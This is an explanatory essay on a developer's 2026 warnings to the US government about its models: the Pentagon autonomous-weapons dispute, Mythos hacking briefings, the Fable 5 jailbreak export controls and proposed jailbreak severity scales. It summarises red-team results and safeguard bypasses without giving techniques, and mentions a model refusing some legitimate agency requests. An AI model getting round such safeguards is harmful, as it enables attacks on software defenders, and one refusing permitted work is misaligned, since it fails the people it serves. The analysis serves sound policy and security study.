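Feedback is the hardest part of the intelligence record for an AI developer to copy. The Canadian unit could check more than a thousand forecasts about events whose outcomes mostly became clear within a year. Catastrophes are too rare to give a developer such a record, but it could build one on smaller questions, such as whether outsiders will find a universal jailbreak within three months or whether a safeguard's block rate will fall after release. Accurate forecasts on those questions would be some reason to trust its staff's judgement, though they couldn't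 confirm an estimate for an event that has never happened.

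## Early 2026: telling the Pentagon about reliability and the Treasury about Mythos

In early 2026, Anthropic warned the US government twice about its own technology. In February it told the Pentagon that current AI was not reliable enough to run weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. In April it told officials at several agencies about the hacking ability of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The first warning was part of a contract dispute that ended with the Pentagon barring Anthropic's products. After the second, the White House discussed working with the company.

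Most of these conversations took place in private, and only the participants and the press have described them. Some emails became public in court, but the fullest accounts of the meetings come from Anthropic's own staff.

### The claim about autonomous weapons

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the lawsuit that followed.

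Anthropic's chief executive publicly gave the company's reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026; the Department of War is the Pentagon's current name for itself). He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He gave no test result, failure rate or example of a mistake. He compared the systems' critical judgement unfavourably with that of trained troops, but didn't say how large the gap was.

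An official could take "not reliable enough" to mean that the model often mistakes a school bus for an army truck, in which case no commander would want it. The phrase could also mean that the mistake is so rare that nobody has measured its rate, and a commander might then ask whether tired soldiers make it more often.

It also matters whether Anthropic knew that its models were unreliable or merely didn't know whether they were reliable. To show that they were unreliable, it would have needed to report failures. It is much easier to defend the claim that it didn't know, because by the rule of three even 3,000 simulated attacks without a mistake would leave room for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Anthropic could have said that nobody had tested its models enough to trust them with this job, and the Pentagon could then have proposed a test.

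The statement did suggest that the judgement might change. Amodei said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. He also said such weapons needed "proper guardrails, which don't exist today". But he didn't say what level of performance would satisfy the company, or describe the guardrails. If he had said that Anthropic would reconsider once a model matched trained soldiers in an agreed set of simulations, the two sides could have negotiated over that standard as well as the contract.

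### Engineering and values in one statement

Amodei's other objection, to mass domestic surveillance, was mainly political. He called it "incompatible with democratic values" and argued that the law had not caught up with AI, which can assemble scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life. A more reliable model would weaken Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons, but it would not answer this objection, because it would also be better at surveillance.

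The statement presented the two objections together and concluded that the company could not "in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's request. A sceptical official could easily mistake the point about reliability for a moral objection in technical language. Amodei separated the two objections better in another statement, quoted by TechCentral.ie, where he gave unreliability as the reason for the weapons exception and fundamental rights as the reason for the surveillance exception.

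He was somewhat more technical in his private emails with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, between December and early March. On 15 January he wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and did not second-guess the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Anthropic also had a technical concern about surveillance, which was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The California court wrote that Anthropic based its view on training and testing, but the court's summary of the emails contains no results.

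There is still some reason to believe the claim, because it was expensive to make. Anthropic had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, and it later estimated that the government's full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A company that wanted only to sell more would have kept quiet. But Claude surged in popularity with consumers around this time, so the refusal may not have been a pure loss. And even if Anthropic sincerely believes a model is unreliable, officials still wouldn't know from that how unreliable it is.

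### The Pentagon's answer

The Pentagon mostly argued about who should decide. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered that every contract for AI services include the words "any lawful use". The day Amodei published his statement, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But it wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes", which he said would keep Anthropic from endangering military operations and troops. Both sides therefore claimed to be protecting troops.

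Hegseth had met Amodei two days earlier. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. The other suppliers' silence is weak evidence that their models are reliable, because they wanted the contracts too. Heck did not recall anyone at the meeting saying that Claude was unsafe or insecure. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms.

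When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth said he was designating the company a "supply chain risk" and accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael set out the technical case in a four-page memo on 2 March. He wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle if it thought the military had crossed one of the company's limits.

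Michael cited two episodes. He said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception to a limit. He also said that an Anthropic executive later questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

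The Pentagon had a reasonable point. A commander who relies on a tool needs to know that it will work, and a refusal at the wrong moment can lead to deaths just as a mistake can. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem. The Pentagon could have asked how often the military version refused legitimate requests, which Anthropic or the department's own testers could have measured.

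But the Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years, and in that time it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." It is hard to see why he would have wanted a deal with a supplier he expected to sabotage its own product.

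### What the courts made of it

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so two courts reviewed his decisions. Their rulings show how officials and judges interpreted Anthropic's account of its technology, though neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

On 27 August the California court ruled against the government. It found that the Pentagon's assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology, which Anthropic could easily have cleared up if asked. Michael had feared that the company could interfere with a running system, or that Claude would "drift" as Anthropic fed it new data. But a model doesn't change once the Pentagon has installed it, and Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what the military asks it. To change Claude's behaviour, the company has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud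 providers test before approving. The government did not dispute any of this in court, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

Anthropic's own wording may have contributed to the confusion. The two restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. But in his February statement, Amodei called them "safeguards" and accused the Pentagon of wanting to "remove" them, which suggests they were built into the software. He didn't mention that Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or change a model after delivery, and an official already worried about a supplier's veto needed to know both.

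The other case went to a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which declined in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. At the hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges cited the technology's limits against Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Anthropic had said that its models were too unreliable for one use, and the judges were now raising unpredictability as a possible reason to exclude them from every use.

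The court ruled for the government on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's main reasons. The law in this case defines a supply chain risk more broadly than the law in the California case, and the majority held that a company can be a risk under it even if its intentions are good. Anthropic had said that it has no back door or remote "kill switch". The court replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using systems "trapped in amber". The majority concluded that this gave Anthropic enough influence to count as a risk.

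Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for deception and sabotage, not for a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

If Henderson is right about the effect, the ruling gives other developers a reason to keep quiet about what their models can't do. The majority would answer that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for anything it said about AI safety. On that reading, a developer can still safely tell the Pentagon that a model is unreliable, as long as it lets the Pentagon decide how to use it. Anthropic wasn't willing to do that because it thought the product would endanger troops and civilians. Other manufacturers do limit how customers may use their products. An aircraft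 maker that states a maximum safe speed doesn't normally offend an air force, but it can show the test results behind the number.

The exclusion was still in force in November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court was likely to agree because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The California decision set aside only the other designation. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with that decision's reading of the narrower law.

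### The April briefings on Mythos

While both cases were under way, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies about Mythos before letting anyone outside the company use it, and later gave government partners access. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, a programme to use the model for defensive cybersecurity. A model that can find flaws in software helps attackers as well as defenders, so defenders want to find and repair the flaws before attackers have a similar model. The Treasury also met the heads of banks that month to discuss Mythos.

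On 17 April Amodei met Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, at the White House. Bessent had announced on 2 March that his department was ending all use of Anthropic's products. Anthropic's evidence to the California court describes the 17 April talks as "productive and constructive" and says they covered ways to work together on Mythos. The government had more freedom to work with Anthropic by then because the court had temporarily blocked the ban on 26 March.

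The White House budget office soon started writing rules that would let agencies use Mythos, and the NSA and NASA began deploying it, according to news reports that the court cites. The executive order of 2 June includes a clearinghouse for software flaws, which fits the concern about Mythos, but the timing alone doesn't show that the April meetings led to the order.

The court's account gives the dates and purpose of the briefings but not the wording. It doesn't record whether officials heard a success rate, a comparison with earlier models, or an estimate of when criminals might have a similar tool. The head of a bank needs such details more than a general description of the danger. Suppose Mythos can break into one in ten systems of the kind the bank runs. If rival models are a year behind, the bank can repair its most important systems in order. If they are only a month behind, it may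 have to take some of those systems offline before repairing them.

The NSA's decision to deploy Mythos is better evidence of the model's ability than anything Anthropic said, because the agency's specialists could try the model themselves. The agencies' actions are the best reply in the court record to a sceptic who dismisses the warning as advertising, as some British parliamentarians did with other warnings from technology executives. The deployment is weaker evidence of danger, because a government team can give the model the government's own source code and plenty of time, while a criminal attacking a bank may have neither.

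### Why the government responded so differently

Anthropic's warnings that its AI wasn't good enough for one job and was alarmingly good at another are compatible, because the two jobs tolerate very different numbers of mistakes. Suppose a model reports 1,000 possible flaws in a bank's software and only 50 are real. Engineers can check them all and discard the false ones, and the bank is safer. Attackers can also fail often, as long as they get in once. But a weapon that was wrong even 10 times out of 1,000 would be a catastrophe. A developer that makes both claims to the same government should explain this difference, because officials might otherwise think the claims contradict each other, which may make both harder to believe.

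The April warning was easier to check. An agency with access to Mythos could run the model on its own software and see within days whether it found real flaws. To check the February claim, the Pentagon would have needed enough realistic trials to reveal rare mistakes, using a weapon it said it didn't plan to deploy.

The two claims also differed in what officials had to do to accept them. For the Pentagon, accepting Anthropic's position in February meant signing a contract that limited what it could do. Officials could accept the warning about Mythos just by believing that they needed a powerful tool that Anthropic was offering to government partners. The experiments on how officials change their minds found that people respond more to welcome news than to unwelcome news, and the warning about Mythos, though bad news about security, came with the offer of something useful.

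Publicity probably mattered as well. The California court found that the private contract negotiations stayed respectful, and that nobody in the government called Anthropic a supply chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute. By late February, Hegseth could not accept the company's terms without publicly backing down. By contrast, senior officials heard about Mythos before the public did, when they had no announced position to defend.

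The officials in the Mythos talks may also simply have been more receptive. The Pentagon led the first dispute, while the White House and civilian agencies were prominent in the Mythos talks. The two cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. The California court drew a narrower conclusion, that a government which truly feared sabotage by Anthropic would not have sought its help with Mythos. The better reception in April also did not last. In June, the government imposed export controls in a dispute over jailbreaks of another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.

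## June 2026: the dispute over jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Three days later the US government imposed export controls, and the company took the model offline. Anthropic had written at launch that it probably couldn't prevent every jailbreak. When researchers at Amazon found one, senior officials concluded that the company had knowingly released a flawed product. The model came back online on 1 July, after more than two weeks of talks about how serious the flaw was and what would count as fixing it.

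### The launch claims

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend important software. Fable 5, the public version, had extra safeguards. Its classifiers looked for requests about subjects such as hacking and biology and passed them to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. When Anthropic announced Fable 5, it described it as a model "we've made safe for general use" and called the new safeguards "robust enough for a general release".

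The qualifications came further down. Outsiders seeking rewards had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, but Britain's AISI had "made progress towards one" in a short test. Anthropic added that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible. It aimed to make them so slow and costly that it could catch attackers before they used them on a large scale.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which runs to more than 300 pages, has the results behind these statements.

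| Testers | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty programme | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on one simpler task |
| Private bounty programme | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
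| Trajectory Labs, an outside tester | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two efforts of about five days each | One jailbreak that exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser, others for simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| AISI | Launch version of Fable 5's safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single hacking questions within hours; later, sometimes several steps of a longer attack |

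The 1,000 hours came from the public programme, whose participants attacked Opus 4.8. That model had the same classifier as Fable 5 but a different probe for the first screening. Only 2,000 submissions targeted Fable 5. Participants also couldn't run highly automated attacks or go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic listed these limits in the system card, but somebody who read only the announcement would probably have thought the 1,000 hours were spent attacking Fable 5.

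AISI's result was the least reassuring. Its method got the model to answer questions about both finding and exploiting software flaws. The method couldn't reliably get the model through a complete long task, but AISI was still working on that when Anthropic released the model. AISI warned that its results were interim and that the time it took doesn't show how Fable 5 compares with other models. These times are therefore not a sound basis for ranking Fable 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for which AISI found a universal jailbreak within six hours.

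Anthropic's system card defined a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all hacking tasks at once. AISI's method did not meet that definition, so the claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak was defensible. But the claim left out that one expert team got answers to hacking questions within hours and partial help with longer attacks within days, which is what a minister would most want to know.

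Anthropic's wording also became less careful. On 9 June its claim about outside organisations covered only long tasks and mentioned AISI's progress in the same sentence. Three days later, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic wrote without either qualification that no testers had yet found a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic expected the classifiers to hold up for several days of continuous attack by top experts, a prediction that outsiders could try to check. AISI got its first answers within hours but had not fully succeeded after more than two days, so whether the prediction came true depends on what "hold up" means.

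The claim that Fable 5 had stronger safeguards than earlier models was better supported. The automated attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 5%, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* described Fable 5's filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. An official could accept this evidence and still ask whether the safeguards were strong enough, because the model was also more dangerous.

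### Amazon's warning and the export controls

Within days of the launch, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so its warning was harder to dismiss as a competitor's complaint.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and he did so the same day. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the most advanced models, including those of other companies.

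Bessent therefore heard about the flaw by phone from a chief executive rather than from the researchers who found it. Whatever Jassy said about other companies' models, the government acted only against Anthropic's.

On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Amodei spoke to several senior officials that day. According to press reports summarised by Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, he argued that the bypass was narrow and had not broken the model's safeguards as a whole. Bessent reportedly told him he was making a bad decision. The company also argued that other available models could do the same things. Citing Politico, Bracy writes in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that officials were "unmoved" because they felt Amazon's findings were proof enough.

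At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required the company to get government approval before letting any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, Amodei called Lutnick when he realised what the letter would mean, and Lutnick replied that taking the models offline was the goal.

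Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak. The company believed the order was based on a report it had seen, and called the affair a misunderstanding.

### Three points on which the accounts conflict

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and that nobody had previously told it of a national security threat. White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them and had used export controls as a last resort. Both accounts could be true if several hours of calls ended in a 90-minute deadline. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that the administration had also threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, but over a foreign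 organisation's access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off that access without any such threat.

They also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to fix the flaw. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Amodei called the jailbreak not serious and refused to fix it. Another source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's first position was that this was "not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused. Amodei may have argued that the flaw didn't justify withdrawing the model, and officials who thought the problem was urgent may have taken this as a refusal to do anything about it.

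The third conflict is about whether the government had approved the launch. Anthropic says it received explicit approval to release Fable 5. Administration officials say the company failed to "honor" the executive order of 2 June. Because that order is voluntary, an official's agreement could have been anything from a formal decision to a polite reply in a meeting. Axios cites no document that would settle the question. Anthropic said on 12 June that the US government had helped red-team the safeguards before launch, so the release probably did not surprise everyone in Washington. But the officials who helped with the testing may not be the ones who later objected.

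### How officials heard the warning

An administration official told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and had distributed the model anyway. Taken literally, this matches what Anthropic had written on 9 June. The company meant it as an honest account of a limit that every developer faces, but the official took it as an admission of carelessness.

The warning was easy to misread because it included so little about what would happen next. Anthropic didn't say how many jailbreaks it expected in the first month, how much harm they might do, or what kind would lead it to withdraw the model. It had promised in the system card to update its defences quickly if a universal jailbreak became public, but it made no comparable promise to officials about smaller ones. So when Amazon found a smaller one, officials couldn't tell whether the system was working as planned or had failed.

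"Narrow" was also an unfortunate word to rely on, because it describes how many things a jailbreak unblocks rather than how dangerous they are. A jailbreak that unblocks only one thing can still be serious if that thing is dangerous. Anthropic did argue that Amazon's jailbreak posed little danger, since the flaws were minor and other models could find them. But its central sentence on 12 June was that a "narrow potential jailbreak" shouldn't cause the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users.

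By 30 June Anthropic had better terms for describing jailbreaks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds minor jailbreaks to the narrow and universal kinds. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifiers only for requests that are very unlikely to cause harm and that Anthropic blocks as a precaution. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then as minor. If officials had known on 9 June that the classifiers deliberately blocked many harmless requests, they might have understood how someone could get past the classifiers without obtaining anything dangerous.

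### Safeguards that nobody can bypass

Herrera and Nolan report that officials insisted Anthropic build guardrails that no user could bypass. Security experts replied that every current AI model can be jailbroken in some way and that nobody knows how to prevent this.

None of the reports explains how officials arrived at the demand, but Anthropic's own messages suggest one explanation. In April it had told the government that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. In June it announced that new safeguards had made the same kind of model safe for everyone. An official who accepted both statements could reasonably conclude that only the safeguards protected the public from a dangerous tool, and that any hole in them was unacceptable. Sacks also said publicly that the issue should be "easily resolved", as if it were an ordinary software bug that a competent company could fix completely.

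Bugs in ordinary software usually have a definite cause, and engineers can often remove them. A classifier, by contrast, learns from examples where to draw the line between harmful and harmless requests. CNAS explains that better examples make the line more accurate but that no model gets every new case right, so some harmful requests will always be classified as harmless. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, proved more generally that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* gives the intuition that a finite set of rules can't cover the endlessly many ways people can phrase the same request.

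The proof shows that a bypass exists, but not whether an attacker would need an afternoon or ten years to find it. Safes have the same problem, and some are rated by how many minutes they resist a skilled burglar with tools. A minister who can't have an unbreakable safeguard can still ask for one that takes longer to break, or for monitoring that detects attackers while they are still trying to break it.

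The government eventually accepted an imperfect safeguard. When it lifted the controls, Anthropic's new classifier still failed to block a small share of attempts, even those using the one technique it had been trained to stop.

### The government's case

The officials had stronger grounds for concern than Anthropic's first statement suggests. Amazon was a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, and a US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests after seeing that the issue needed attention. Axios doesn't report the results, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests found more than Amazon had.

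Officials also had a reason to treat Fable 5 differently from other models with similar weaknesses. One told Axios, as Nolan reports, that the other models on the market didn't pose the same risk because none exceeded Mythos's level of ability. A jailbreak gives an attacker only the abilities the model already has, so one that removed Fable 5's safeguards might give the attacker one of the best hacking tools in the world.

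That argument exposes a gap in Anthropic's defence. The company showed that weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's report. This is good evidence that Amazon's results gave attackers nothing new, but it doesn't show what the same method could have achieved against harder targets. Anthropic later said that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but on the evening of 12 June it had reviewed a demonstration and a report and was still promising further details.

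Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, wanting to show that it had already solved the problem and was only making final adjustments, according to the US official. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the NSA also judged the first repairs inadequate, and Anthropic then made more. Both are technical bodies that could test the safeguards themselves, so their judgement deserves more weight than the politicians' remarks.

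Acting before investigating can also be sensible when a mistaken action is easier to undo than a mistaken delay. The government could restore a model after three weeks, but it couldn't undo a break-in at a bank. The pause also did harm, however. British hospitals were piloting Fable 5 when it became unavailable, according to the member of Parliament Al Carns. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote to Lutnick and the national cyber director that the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Bracy reports that they thought Anthropic's models were "quite good" at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". A proportionate order might have set a short deadline for tests and specified which result would end the ban. Anthropic mentions neither a deadline nor such a result in its account of the government's letter.

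### The talks and the return of the model

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The first round of talks ended on Tuesday with the controls still in place. By Thursday, Politico was reporting that the two sides were working on a deal to restore the models and develop a joint way of judging when a jailbreak is dangerous.

By then, the discussions had moved from senior officials to specialists. A source told Axios that Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, could go through the model's behaviour under attack line by line with government experts. The government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

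Anthropic published the results of its investigation on 30 June, after giving the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small and much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. The experts had made a similar point about rival models in their letter. However, the comparison comes from the company with the most to gain from it, and it covers only the tasks Amazon chose.

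Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in a very small share of cases the model may still give information, but without enough detail to help an attacker. This result is useful, but it doesn't show how well the classifier would block techniques that nobody has reported yet. Even a 99% block rate offers less protection than it seems to if an attacker can keep trying. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which inconveniences customers.

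According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is hard to reconcile with the US official's account that CAISI rejected the first changes, unless CAISI thought the safeguards were strong in general but too weak against this technique. Resilient Cyber later turned the general praise into a claim that CAISI had independently verified the 99% figure, which Anthropic's post doesn't say.

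As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that the partners could test both before a release. Officials who have tried to break a safeguard themselves depend less on the developer's description of it. Anthropic also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to let it test the repairs.

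### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic argued that the dispute had been hard to settle partly because developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. After the model returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for this purpose, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Its five levels are CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

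To find the level, an assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
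- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the assessor rates the jailbreak CJS-0 and stops. Otherwise the total gives a provisional level, which the assessor may raise but not lower. Reasons to raise it include a single output that is dangerous in itself, such as one that reveals a serious, previously unknown flaw in widely used software, and a jailbreak that the developer can't fix soon.

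The floor prevents a company from explaining away an awkward score. It also lets an assessor raise a jailbreak's level if they think the total is too low, which is useful because very different jailbreaks can have the same total. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other three axes might help an expert attack a power station, while one that scores 1 on all four axes might help a beginner with several minor tasks.

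Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging tool. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when nothing else could, the attacker would have gained a great deal, so the jailbreak would have been severe. If a jailbroken model does the same today, the attacker gains nothing, because every security scanner already detects the flaw, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

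A CJS level therefore needs a date. It also measures how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, not how much danger a hospital is in. If rival models without safeguards catch up with Fable 5 next year, a jailbreak of Fable 5 could fall from CJS-3 to CJS-0 even if nobody has fixed it. A minister could easily mistake the lower level for good news, but the hospital would be in more danger because attackers would no longer need the jailbreak.

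On this scale, Amazon's finding would probably be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that many existing models could do the same. Officials may notice that Anthropic drafted the scale just after the dispute, and that it would have supported Anthropic's position. The principle is still sound, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does little harm. But the rating depends heavily on who chooses the tasks and which other models they try.

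### The CNAS proposal

CNAS published its own four axes on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline.

| Question | CJS scale | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is what the jailbreak unblocks, given what attackers can already get? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How many people could get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
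| How much work does it take to turn it into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | Partly in diffusion |
| Does it work only for single answers, or also for long tasks? | No separate axis | Depth |

Depth is the most useful addition, because it would have let Anthropic describe AISI's finding accurately: the jailbreak worked on single questions and sometimes on several steps of a longer task, but not reliably on a whole task. An official could have understood that sentence without deciding whether the jailbreak counted as universal.

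CNAS focuses on who should judge jailbreaks and doesn't turn its axes into a score. It proposes that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models from several companies and then assess the risk. In June, this process could have answered the main question, whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything that other models didn't, without relying on Anthropic's tests. Depending on the risk, the government might then ask for a repair, limit access to users whose identity the company has checked, or have the model taken offline. It could also help likely targets strengthen their security.

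Anthropic promised to start deploying its first countermeasures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class, but its draft didn't propose a severity level at which a government should intervene. So two sides could agree that a jailbreak is CJS-2 and still disagree about whether to take the model offline.

### Uptake and criticism

On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a rating system with similar axes. The idea now has support beyond one company, but the proposal is still some way from being a standard that governments use.

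Anthropic has started to describe results by severity. In the system card for a later model, Fable 5.1, it wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". This is more informative than "no universal jailbreak" because it takes account of how much harm a jailbreak could do. But it has a similar weakness, because "critical" is the top level of the scale and the sentence alone does not rule out several jailbreaks at the level below.

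The most detailed criticism, in Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has scored software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. CVSS gave the industry a common language, but many organisations used the score to decide what to repair first, although it doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected computer matters. The US cybersecurity agency has since replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines with a method that takes these factors into account. A jailbreak score could mislead in the same way, because the same technique is far more dangerous against a model that can change a company's live systems than against a chatbot that answers customers' questions.

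The newsletter also objects to developers maintaining the scale for their own models and favors an independent body. It suggests a rival scoring system from OWASP, a software security nonprofit. The newsletter's author discloses being a founding member of that project, so the recommendation isn't impartial, but the objection to self-scoring is fair.

AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* criticises how developers receive reports of jailbreaks. Anthropic has an open channel for reporting jailbreaks that help with hacking, but a closed programme for those involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The article attributes the difference to outside pressure after the Fable 5 dispute, not to the size of the risks. If the article is right, a severity scale that covers only hacking will leave ministers poorly informed about other dangers that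 could be worse.

### Why the two sides disagreed

Some people close to the administration blame the dispute on poor communication. "It's like they just speak in different languages," one source told Axios. Anthropic's wording could have caused misunderstanding, since it announced a "safe" model and gave officials no threshold for acting. But Amodei explained the difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks directly to senior officials without changing their minds. Clearer wording at launch might have helped more than any explanation on 12 June, when Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the flaw sound minor.

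Distrust probably explains more of the speed and severity of the response. Citing The Washington Post, Herrera and Nolan write that after the government approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, Anthropic told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. The NSA was also pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. This suggests that Amazon's report gave officials a reason to do what part of the government already wanted.

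The role of politics is harder to assess. Sacks had clashed with Anthropic for months, and the Pentagon was still fighting the company in court over its contract terms. The White House denied any connection with that dispute. Bessent took Jassy's warning seriously, but he is unlikely to have wanted a pretext for acting against Anthropic, because he had earlier helped it regain the administration's trust. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also on hold around the time Fable 5 returned, while OpenAI held daily technical talks with the government. This suggests that official caution had spread beyond one unpopular company, although OpenAI never faced a public ban.

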